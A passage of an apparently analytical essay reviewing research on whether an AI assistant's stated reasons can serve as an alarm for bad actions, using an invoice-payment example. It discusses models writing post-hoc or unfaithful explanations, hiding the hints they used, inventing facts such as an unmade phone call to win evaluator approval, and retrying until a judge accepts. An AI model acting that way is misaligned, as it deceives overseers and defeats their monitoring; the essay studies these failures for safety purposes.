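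This matters to a firm that adds the alarm to an assistant it already trusts. If the assistant now writes a justification before each payment, it may make different payments from the ones the firm tested, so the firm should measure the assistant's accuracy again. If the assistant writes the justification afterwards, most payments would stay the same, at least for a model like Qwen or Gemma. But it would then be explaining a decision it had already made, and the fourth premise could fail in that case.

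### Checking simulated people against real ones

The housing study also shows that a model can look accurate about a population while being wrong about groups within it. Respondents were less willing to support the development when it was closer to their homes, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among owners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came close, predicting a difference of 0.242. But it predicted almost no difference among Republicans (0.044 instead of 0.335) and too large a difference among independents (0.500 instead of 0.326), and these errors partly cancelled out.

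The models also made people too alike. Within a typical group, such as Democrats who rent, the variance of Qwen's answers was about a tenth of that of real people's answers. Phi gave the same answer every time in at least half of the comparisons. Such a model would be wrong about a manager whose habits differ from those of most managers.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers decide whether simulated respondents are good enough. In the largest comparison it describes, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published studies, but they also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. Predictions about individuals can be better than this suggests. In one project, researchers interviewed 1,000 people at length and built a simulation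 of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

That is encouraging for human-modeling agents in general, but it concerns answers rather than reasons. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers treat a model's stated reasons as further evidence that its simulated choices are realistic, and advise caution. Psychologists have spent years learning how people's explanations go wrong, but a model's explanations can go wrong in ways they haven't learned to recognise.

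A better approach is to check whether a reason correctly predicts behaviour. Hullman and colleagues describe how Binz and colleagues took a strategy that a language model had described in words, turned it into a working model of choice and tested how well it predicted people's behaviour. An office could do something similar with justifications that state a rule. If the assistant predicts that the manager would say, "I always pay this supplier the day the invoice arrives," the office can check the payment records to see whether she does.

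Hullman and colleagues prefer a method called statistical calibration, which uses a sample of real answers to correct estimates based on a larger number of simulated ones. The office could ask the manager for her reasons for a random sample of actions and compare them with the assistant's predictions. This would give a good estimate of how often the assistant is right about her ordinary reasons, but it would reveal very little about anomalous actions because a random sample would probably miss them. Calibration also corrects averages, whereas the judge has to assess each sentence separately.

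### When the predicted reason is correct

Even perfect predictions of the reasons people give would leave some bad actions undetected. People may confabulate these reasons, so a model can predict them correctly without identifying what caused the action.

Suppose the manager pays one supplier promptly because her accounting software turns that supplier's overdue invoices bright red, which irritates her. If asked, she would sincerely say she likes to treat suppliers well. The assistant learns both the prompt payments and the explanation. When the firm changes its software, the red warnings disappear and she starts paying at the end of the month. The assistant keeps proposing prompt payments and predicting the same explanation, which she would still give for them. The third premise holds perfectly here, but the alarm does not detect the change because the stated reason never depended on the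 red warnings.

A generic reason can also hide a wrong prediction about an individual, as in the courier example. In the gamble described earlier, 71% of people chose option B. An assistant that predicted B for everyone would be wrong about the other 29%, and could justify each wrong prediction by saying that B pays more on average and at worst pays only $2 less. A judge would probably find this reason convincing, since it may well be why many people chose B.

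More specific reasons would help, because they are easier to compare with what the person usually does. The sunscreen results suggest that current models predict specific reasons less accurately. Training a model to match people's reasons on average also somewhat favours vague answers, since "it seemed like good value" will be roughly right for many customers, while "it won't leave a white film on my face" will be right for only a few.

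Anomalous actions pose a further difficulty. The assistant learns from actions the manager took and the reasons she gave for them, so nearly every example pairs an action with a reason she considered good enough. If asked about the payment to the new account, she might say, "I wouldn't have paid that without ringing them first." No payment in her records would have an explanation like that, so an assistant that has learned only from those records will tend to give the sort of reason that normally accompanies a payment.

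The sunscreen survey avoided this gap by asking both women who wanted the product and women who didn't for their reasons. An office could collect similar examples by asking the manager to explain the payments she refuses or delays. It could also show her invented payments, without suggesting that she had made them, and record what she says about the ones she would never make.

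## Explanations written to fit an action already chosen

The alarm's fourth premise is that the assistant doesn't merely compose a defence of its action. If it can write a good reason for any payment, the judge can't use its reasons to decide which payments to stop. The risk depends partly on whether the assistant chooses the payment or the reason first.

### The order of action and reason

An assistant can write the reason before the action, write the action before the reason, or produce both together, for example by drafting several complete pairs and choosing one. For a perfect predictor, the order would make no difference. If *s* is the situation, *a* the action and *r* the reason, then:

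P(a and r | s) = P(r | s) × P(a | s, r) = P(a | s) × P(r | s, a)

The middle expression describes predicting the reason first and then the action, and the last describes predicting the action first and then the reason. The two expressions give the same probability for any given pair of reason and action. In real models the probability depends on the order, which is why asking for the reason first changed many of the choices that Cai and colleagues collected.

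The final term, P(r | s, a), is the probability that the manager would give a particular reason if she had taken the action, so a reason written second tends to defend that action. Suppose the assistant can't see the phone log, and there is an even chance that the manager has already rung the supplier. She pays the new account 98% of the time if she has rung and 2% of the time if she hasn't, so she has rung in 98% of the cases where she pays. Once the assistant has chosen to pay, an accurate prediction of her reason will nearly always mention a phone call, even when nobody made one.

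Writing the reason first wouldn't solve this problem, because the assistant would still have to guess whether she had called. About half the time it would write that she had, and then it would pay. Either the assistant or the judge needs access to the phone log.

*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasons that language models write for other people's actions. Developers use such reasons to fill gaps in records of behaviour, as with the shopping data described earlier. These reasons may fit an action without explaining it. If someone orders orange juice in a café, "I like orange juice" explains the choice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but it would be a better reason for ordering water.

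Their method tests a reason by giving a model the situation and the reason, but not the action, which the model then tries to reconstruct. The researchers applied this to things said or written by eight people: two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. For each past remark, they generated four reasons and kept the one that led to the closest reconstruction. They then used these remarks and reasons as examples for a model predicting what the person would say next. Another model compared these predictions with ones based on untested reasons. Excluding ties, it judged them closer to what the person actually said 54.7% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected if the test made no difference.

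A test like this would expose an empty reason such as "It needed doing," but it would miss "The invoice has a new account number on it and it's due today, so I paid it there." Anyone can infer the payment from that second reason, even if the manager would never make it.

### Reasons that come first but change nothing

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it may already have chosen the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. For each question, they made a model answer without any reasoning, and also cut off its reasoning after each sentence and made it answer from there. This showed when its answer changed.

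Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens (words or parts of words). The results varied greatly between tasks. The figures below ignore brief changes that the model soon reversed.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Queries in which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% |
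| Writing a search query | 63.0% |
| Maths problems, mostly with numerical answers | 23.5% |

Choosing a tool from a list is the task most like choosing whether to pay, hold or query an invoice, so the top row is discouraging. But the right tool may often have been obvious, and a quick decision can still have a good explanation. A manager who immediately sees that an invoice is a duplicate can say correctly why she refused to pay it.

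Datta and colleagues did not test very large models, and the maths results show that reasoning often does change an answer. On harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and competition mathematics, 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the answer last changed.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for signs of a model's answer in its internal activity before it began to reason. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions. For each model, they averaged the activity just before reasoning, separately for questions it went on to answer "yes" and questions it went on to answer "no". They then used the difference between the two averages to predict the model's answers to new questions.

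Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case would rank above a randomly chosen "no" case in the predictions, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable. They ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether statements about sport were plausible, and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning helped the models most on the logic questions, so it makes sense that their answers to those questions were less settled before they reasoned.

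The researchers then pushed the models towards wrong answers by adding or subtracting the same difference while the models wrote. This often worked, and much more often than pushes of equal size in unrelated directions. One model had answered a sports question correctly, but after the push it changed its answer and supported the new one with the false statement "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In other cases, a model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and some answers had both faults.

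This experiment comes close to the situation in the fourth premise, because something other than the written reasoning forces the answer. In the office, a false fact would be an invented phone call, which the judge could detect only by checking. A conclusion that doesn't follow would be "The account number doesn't match our records, so I paid it," and a careful judge would stop that payment without looking anything up. An alarm that rates plausibility should therefore work better when the assistant argues badly than when it invents facts.

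The pushing continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have partly affected those answers directly. Cox and colleagues also tried one model trained to reason at length. They had some success in reading its answers in advance but little in changing them.

### Planting hints and editing the reasoning

Researchers have several ways to test whether a model's explanation is faithful. These tests are relevant here because they show how far a model's stated reasons can differ from whatever determined its answer, although faithfulness is not the same as predicting what the manager would say.

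One test is to plant a hint and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models often chose "(A)" for the next question too, and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that explanations from later models trained to reason are more faithful than those from other models, but still far from perfect. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on such models. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of the cases where they used it.

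A supplier's email can act as a hint in the same way. If the assistant pays the new account because of instructions in the email, but mentions only the due date in its explanation, the judge won't learn that the email was the reason.

Hint tests are becoming less useful because hints change newer models' answers less often. If a hint has no effect on the answer, there is nothing for the explanation to disclose. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

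Readers may also find it hard to tell from the text alone whether a hint mattered. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compared cases where a hint had changed a model's answer with cases where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. For Qwen and Gemma models, a simple detector that used the model's internal activity separated the two much better than a monitor that read the written reasoning. The advantage was smaller for Llama. Like the monitor, the alarm's judge has only the written text to go on.

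Another method is to edit or remove the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with three dots, no more than 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with an argument for the wrong answer changed more than half of each model's answers about anachronisms, although reasoning had helped less on that task than on the others. So a model can follow a bad argument it is given even when it may not need reasoning to reach its answer.

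Herrewijnen and colleagues object to drawing conclusions from a single run of such a test. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer after an edit may be due to chance. Testers need to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This is a problem for an alarm that checks routine office work. Deciding whether to pay an invoice usually takes little reasoning, so the assistant could often decide without using the reason it writes.

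### Predicting answers to changed questions

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different case, a property researchers call simulatability. *ALMANACS*, a 2023 benchmark, found that, averaged over its topics, none of the explanation methods it tested helped another model predict behaviour better than having no explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical test, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted what the first model would decide about another real patient, who differed in one or two respects. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000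 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they would have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model wrote the explanations. Gains averaged 6% on moral dilemmas and 43% on predicting diabetes.

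Between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, with a rate of around 7% for the leading models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the vehicle continue and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle, though it sounded reasonable, did not describe how the model chose.

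Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, this reduced the average gain from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across all five model families, the reduction ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information about its decisions that an unrelated model's doesn't, but the unrelated model's explanation is almost as useful.

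The study varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, but its main results don't separate the two orders. Hong and Roth (2026) compared them directly in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small models answered questions about short passages, and another model predicted each one's answer to a second question about the same passage. Explanations written after the first answer raised the predicting model's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, compared with 18.4 to 24.0 points for reasoning written beforehand.

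Most of that larger gain probably came from information about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. They had also asked for the explanations written after the answer to be concise, so length may account for part of the difference between the gains from reasoning and from explanations.

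*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), an earlier study using yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, found no advantage in reasoning first. The stronger of two judge models gained 15.6 points from explanations written after the answer and 14.9 from reasoning written before it. Explanations raised the accuracy of 28 human volunteers only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

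An office could check whether an explanation is a defence of an action already chosen by changing the facts and running the case again. Suppose the assistant proposes paying the new account and writes that the manager rang the supplier on the old number. Engineers could rerun the invoice with a phone log that shows no call. If the assistant now holds the payment, the call probably mattered. If it still pays and still mentions a call, the explanation was a defence. They could test the due date the same way by moving it to the following month.

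Passing this test wouldn't show that the manager would have made the payment. But if the assistant faithfully reported that it pays whatever account is on the invoice, the judge would see the bad rule stated plainly, which the alarm depends on.

The studies above test models' explanations of their own answers, so they are only indirect evidence about how well an assistant would predict the manager's explanations. A more direct test of the fourth premise would give the assistant payments that the manager would never make and have it predict what she would say about them. An assistant that satisfied the premise would often write a weak reason or "I wouldn't have done that," while one that produced a smooth justification every time would fail.

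### Training for the evaluator's approval

Christiano's evaluator rewards actions and justifications that could have come from the human, which should make the assistant better at imitating the human. If the training cases include changed account numbers, and the manager always phones to confirm before paying, the evaluator can learn that she wouldn't pay without confirming. The assistant then gets more reward for holding the payment than for making it.

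The assistant can also earn more by keeping the payment and improving the reason. Suppose an evaluator who can't see the phone log gives these marks out of 10 to three versions of the same bad payment:

| Reason written for the payment | Mark |
|---|---|
| "It's due today, so I paid it there." | 2 |
| "They've moved to a new bank, so I updated our records." | 5 |
| "I rang the number we already had and they confirmed it." | 9 |

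The average mark is about 5.3, so training that rewards above-average answers, as in the study of gambles, would favour the phone call and discourage the other two reasons. The payment would stay the same. If holding the payment also earned 9, the evaluator's marks would not favour the cautious action over the invented call.

The habit could develop without any fraud in the training data. Most training cases are ordinary payments, where the assistant already takes the right action and only its stated reason can improve. The assistant would learn which phrases the evaluator rates highly, such as mentions of checking and confirming, and could later use them to justify a bad payment.

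Suppose training for approval changed the made-up detector described earlier, so that the judge gave a low rating to 10% of anomalous actions instead of 70%, and to 1% of ordinary ones instead of 5%. The office would get about two false alarms a day instead of ten, but the detector would catch only one in ten anomalies instead of seven. The manager would notice the drop in alarms immediately and could mistake it for progress, because it might take months to discover the payments the detector had missed.

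*Recon* provides some evidence that rewarding a model only for accurate predictions can make its reasoning less useful for later predictions. Its developers trained one model to write reasoning and then a predicted remark, rewarding it only for how closely the remark matched the real one. When they used its reasoning as examples for predicting later remarks, the predictions won only 38.4% of comparisons with those based on untested, after-the-fact reasons.

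They trained other models to write reasons from which a separate, fixed model could reconstruct the person's remark. In tests on the two prime ministers, the smallest of these models won 70.0% of comparisons, while the other three won between 50.0% and 56.4%. Neither reward measured how convincing a reason sounded, so the effect of this training on an alarm that flags implausible explanations remains untested.

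### Penalising explanations that "sound fishy"

In a forum exchange about a proposal called imitative generalisation, one participant suggested training a system to predict the future and explain its predictions, rewarding it for accuracy and penalising explanations that "sound fishy". This would add a version of the plausibility alarm to the training.

Imitative generalisation, which builds on an idea of Christiano's, is meant to control how a system handles unfamiliar cases. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is standing on snow. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. People would think that rule absurd, even though it fits all the labelled photographs.

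The proposal therefore searches for a set of instructions, *z*, with the highest value of:

log P(z) + the sum of log P(y | x, z) over the labelled examples

The first term measures how likely people think the instructions are before they see the examples. The second measures how well people who follow the instructions can predict each label *y* from its photograph *x*. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" scores well on both. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to copy their labels.

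According to a reply in the exchange, the weakness of penalising fishy explanations instead is that nothing would make the explanation match the reasoning behind the prediction, so a sensible explanation would not show how the system would behave in a new case. For example, the network could keep using white pixels while it wrote about fluffy coats. In imitative generalisation, people have to make their predictions from the instructions, so the instructions affect the result.

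The invoice example has the same structure. Both "pay the account on the invoice" and "pay the account on file" fit three years of payments. People in the office would reject the first rule if they saw it written down, because anyone can print a new number on an invoice. They could then apply the second rule to the changed invoice and train the assistant on the result. If they penalized fishy explanations instead, the assistant might learn to describe the second rule while still following the first.

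The full proposal is much harder to carry out than the penalty, which needs only a judge who reads explanations. A written rule might be enough for supplier accounts, but instructions covering everything a manager knows could be too long for people to write, check or follow.

### Keeping the plausibility score out of training

The simplest protection is to train the assistant on the manager's actual words and use the judge's ratings only after training. The assistant would then gain nothing from writing a better reason than the manager gave. If she said "No idea, I always do it that way", the right prediction would be that sentence, however badly the judge might rate it. The drawback is that the ratings could no longer discourage inhuman actions during training, which is part of what Christiano wanted from the evaluator.

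The score can still influence the assistant after developers remove it from the reward. If they compare ten versions of the assistant and keep the one that raises the fewest alarms, they may be selecting the one that writes the best excuses. If they retrain the assistant on last month's approved payments, they train it on reasons the judge accepted, including any that got a bad payment through.

Retries cause the same problem during use. Suppose the judge has a 30% chance of accepting each reason the assistant writes for a bad payment, and the assistant can try again after each rejection. If the attempts are independent, there is a 76% chance that the judge accepts a reason within four tries. The assistant should therefore write only one reason for each proposed payment, and a rejection should go to the manager.

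Even a judge that the model was never trained against can miss misconduct. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes evidence that models sometimes leave misconduct out of their reasoning when nobody has trained them to satisfy a monitor.

Developers could also train explanations for qualities other than plausibility. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes rewarding models when their reasoning matches their behaviour. Developers would test this by changing the factor a model gave as decisive and checking whether the model then acted as its reasoning implied. Mayne and colleagues likewise suggest that their measure of predictive gain could be a training goal.

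In the office example, the assistant would be rewarded for mentioning a phone call only if it stopped paying when the log had no record of one. It would get no reward for the due-date excuse if it paid the new account whatever the date. An assistant that paid any account printed on an invoice would be rewarded for admitting this. The judge could keep a separate plausibility rating for the alarm.

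## How plausible explanations sway the judge

The fifth premise is that the judge can tell a good reason from a poor one. This would be hard even if the assistant never trained on the judge's ratings, because an assistant that learned from articulate people will write fluently about good and bad payments alike. Fluent reasons could make the judge worse at telling good payments from bad ones. They could also make the judge more willing to accept both, which would need a different remedy.

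### Accepting more without judging better

Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory. Suppose the judge forms an impression of how sound each payment is. Good payments seem sounder on average, but some bad ones seem sounder than some good ones. The judge accepts every payment that seems sounder than a certain cut-off and rejects the rest.

Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of a bad payment and that of a good one, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between those two averages, so it is negative when the cut-off lies below the midpoint. Both can be worked out from how often the judge rejects each kind of payment:

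d′ = z(share of bad payments rejected) − z(share of good payments rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of bad payments rejected) + z(share of good payments rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(84%) is about 1, while z(31%) and z(16%) are about −0.5 and −1. A judge with a d′ of 0 rejects good and bad payments equally often. A judge with a lower c accepts more payments, both good and bad.

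Suppose a judge sees 100 bad payments and 100 good ones with no reasons attached, and rejects 69 of the bad and 31 of the good. That gives a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. The assistant then adds fluent reasons, and the judge rejects only 50 of the bad and 16 of the good. The d′ is still 1, but c has fallen to −0.5. The judge now approves 50 bad payments instead of 31, but its accuracy falls only from 69% to 67% because it also approves 15 more good ones.

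An office could correct for a lower criterion by flagging payments at a milder level of doubt, but changing the cut-off would not make up for a loss of discriminability.

### Fourteen model judges

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities in AI models that judge answers to questions about pictures. Its benchmark, JUPE, keeps the picture, question and proposed answer the same and varies only the explanation. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. The proposed answer was wrong for 96 questions and right for 84. Each of 14 judges labelled the proposed answers definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the researchers counted either "incorrect" label as a rejection.

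Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the answers and most of the explanations. For example, one question asked which country on a chart finished with the second-lowest GDP. To justify the answer "Ethiopia", the model wrote that Pakistan's line ended lowest and Ethiopia's was just above it. Besides plain justifications like this, the judges saw reasoning the model had written with its answer, and arguments rewritten with 41 persuasion techniques, including compliments and threats. They also saw two kinds of deliberately poor explanation, shown in the last two rows below.

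| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vague text with no specifics | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Explanation borrowed from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when they saw explanations, by 12.7 percentage points with plain justifications and 13.8 with reasoning traces. The persuasion techniques added nothing on average. Judges also rejected fewer right answers, so most of the change was in the criterion, which fell by an average of 0.39 with plain justifications and 0.45 with reasoning traces. Discriminability rose by 0.04 and 0.09 respectively, too little to distinguish from no change. As in the invented example, the problem was hard to see from accuracy,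 which fell by less than two points from 58.3%.

Plausible explanations changed even confident verdicts. When judges saw a plausible explanation, they accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had labelled definitely incorrect without one. They called 23% of these answers definitely correct. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, but judges accepted only 10% when the added text was vague.

Many of these judges didn't know the right answer. On average, they answered only 52% of the questions correctly. Cai, Wang and colleagues also gave them easier questions, of which they answered 93% correctly. On these questions, knowledge protected the judges a good deal, though not completely. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw a persuasive argument.

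Judges also did better when they could see the evidence. With the real picture and no explanation, 11 of the judges rejected 42.6% of wrong answers and 25.9% of right ones. With a blank picture, they rejected 59.9% of wrong answers and 54.3% of right ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. A judge who can't see the phone log has much the same difficulty when the assistant mentions a call.

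Two judges did not follow the general pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with a plausible one. Its criterion rose by about the same small amount with vague text, so it seems to have reacted to the presence of extra text and not to the support that text gave. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and 38.5% with a plain justification. Its discriminability improved with the justification, but also with vague text. On a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, plausible explanations made Luna more accepting, as they did most of the other judges.

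When wrong answers came with plausible explanations, the other four proprietary models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer of them, and the eight open models rejected about 20 points fewer on average. The researchers ran the proprietary models at their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger models exist, so an office might find a judge that is harder to sway. The office would have to test that judge on its own payments, because Luna's resistance did not carry over from one set of questions to another.

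### Reasons that don't fit the case

The borrowed explanations provide the best evidence that an implausible explanation can raise an alarm, because they show that judges notice when the reasoning is irrelevant to the case. These explanations were written for one question and attached to another from the same field. One described a rise in Tajikistan's share of a disease burden from about 1.0% to 1.5%. All 14 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, became more likely to reject answers that came with borrowed reasoning, and the average criterion rose by 0.95.

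The judges also rejected 54.0% of right answers, up from 23.3%, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. But the experiment made this likely, because right and wrong answers received borrowed reasoning equally often, so a poor explanation gave the judges no information about whether the answer was right. The alarm assumes that poor reasons usually accompany bad actions. If they do, reacting strongly to poor reasons would help.

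The averages in the table suggest that if every wrong answer came with borrowed reasoning and every right answer with its own plain justification, the judges would reject 74.5% of the wrong answers and 12.6% of the right ones. A rejection would then have a likelihood ratio of about 5.9, compared with 1.8 when no answer has an explanation. If every answer came with a plain justification, the ratio would be about 2.4. This is somewhat higher than with no explanations because the judges would reject only the answers they found most doubtful, but they would accept 70% of the wrong answers.

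A ratio of 5.9 is a generous estimate for an office, because a paragraph about Tajikistan is obviously out of place, while "it's due today, so I paid it there" is about the right invoice and states a true fact about it. The judge has to notice that the due date doesn't explain where the payment went, which is harder than noticing that an explanation is off topic.

The model judges were also surprisingly tolerant of vague explanations, which mentioned "all relevant factors" and "key visual elements" without naming any. These explanations barely affected the models' verdicts, but people rated them poorly. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well each explanation read as reasoning for its answer, people gave the vague text 1.96, the borrowed reasoning 1.88 and the plausible explanations about 4.5. If the assistant wrote, "Having reviewed everything relevant, I was satisfied that this was in order,"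 a model judge might treat the payment much as if it had come with no reason.

However, the models judged the answer, while the people rated the explanation. The alarm's judge rates the reason, so it might catch vague text that JUPE's judges ignored. A smaller test hints at this. When five judges had to consider correctness, fit with the picture and explanation quality together, plain justifications reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points, compared with 12.8 under the usual instructions.

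### Telling the judge to be careful

Simple warnings did little when Cai, Wang and colleagues gave ten of the judges one extra sentence of instruction before they read persuasive arguments. When given no explanation, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers.

| Extra instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
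| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Asking for caution worked best, but its effect varied by judge. Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but also 24.8% of right ones, up from 9.8%. InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers when asked to be cautious. Having judges reason step by step before giving a verdict helped little. In a test with six open models, plain justifications raised the average rating of wrong answers by 14.1 points out of 100 under the usual procedure and by 11.5 when the judges reasoned first.

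The office could correct for this shift more dependably by collecting graded ratings and choosing the cut-off from cases whose outcome it already knows. These cases should include reasons written by the same assistant, because the size of the shift depends on both the judge and the text. A stricter cut-off would also bring back false alarms, which already outnumber correct flags when anomalies are rare.

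### People who read explanations

Researchers worried that people relied too much on AI advice before language models were common. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Other researchers found that explanations could help people use advice more appropriately. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues connect such results to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations.

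In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how arguments affect judgments of plausibility, which the alarm's judge has to make. They took 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, they chose the accepted answer and a wrong one, then had GPT-4o argue for or against each answer. People gave 3,000 ratings of the answers, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

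A supporting argument raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 on questions about social situations and 0.45 on general ones. It lowered the average rating of accepted answers by 0.26 and 0.44 respectively. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt. The average gap between accepted and wrong answers therefore shrank from 1.76 to 1.03 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones. If people had only become more lenient or more strict, the ratings of both kinds of answer would have moved in the same direction, so people appear to have become worse at telling them apart. The comparison is imperfect because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

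Given the same task, 17 language models raised their average ratings of both accepted and wrong answers when shown arguments for them, but the rise was two to four times as large for wrong answers. This is partly because accepted answers were already rated near the top of the scale.

In an office, arguing for the obvious could cause false alarms. A human judge who receives a paragraph on why the manager ordered printer toner may start to suspect that something is wrong with the order.

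Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured people's trust in wrong answers. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions, every one with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations written to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

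In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they relied on what they already knew, their trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. This contrast probably overstates the effect of choosing to rely on an explanation, since someone who spots a mistake will naturally say they used their own knowledge. Across all cases, people trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones. They never saw the explanations that scored lowest for trustworthiness, because the researchers had discarded them.

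Trust in wrong answers depended heavily on the question. On easy questions, it averaged 3.69, compared with 4.98 for right answers, but on hard ones people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more on business questions, where the averages were 5.07 for wrong answers and 4.56 for right ones. In mathematics and logic, people trusted wrong answers much less, perhaps because they could follow the argument and find the fault. A supplier's account number is harder to check, because careful reading won't show whether it is correct.

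The alarm's judge must also stay alert after a long run of good reasons. Fan and colleagues found that people trusted an answer almost equally whether the previous one was right or wrong. Trust was much higher after longer runs of answers that people had trusted, but people who trust everything will have longer runs anyway. Three-quarters of the study's answers were wrong, so it can't show how trust changes when wrong answers are rare.

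### When a poor explanation helped

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve the problems, but they knew enough to follow an explanation. There were five groups of about 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. The last two columns below were calculated from the published percentages using the formulas given earlier.

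| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

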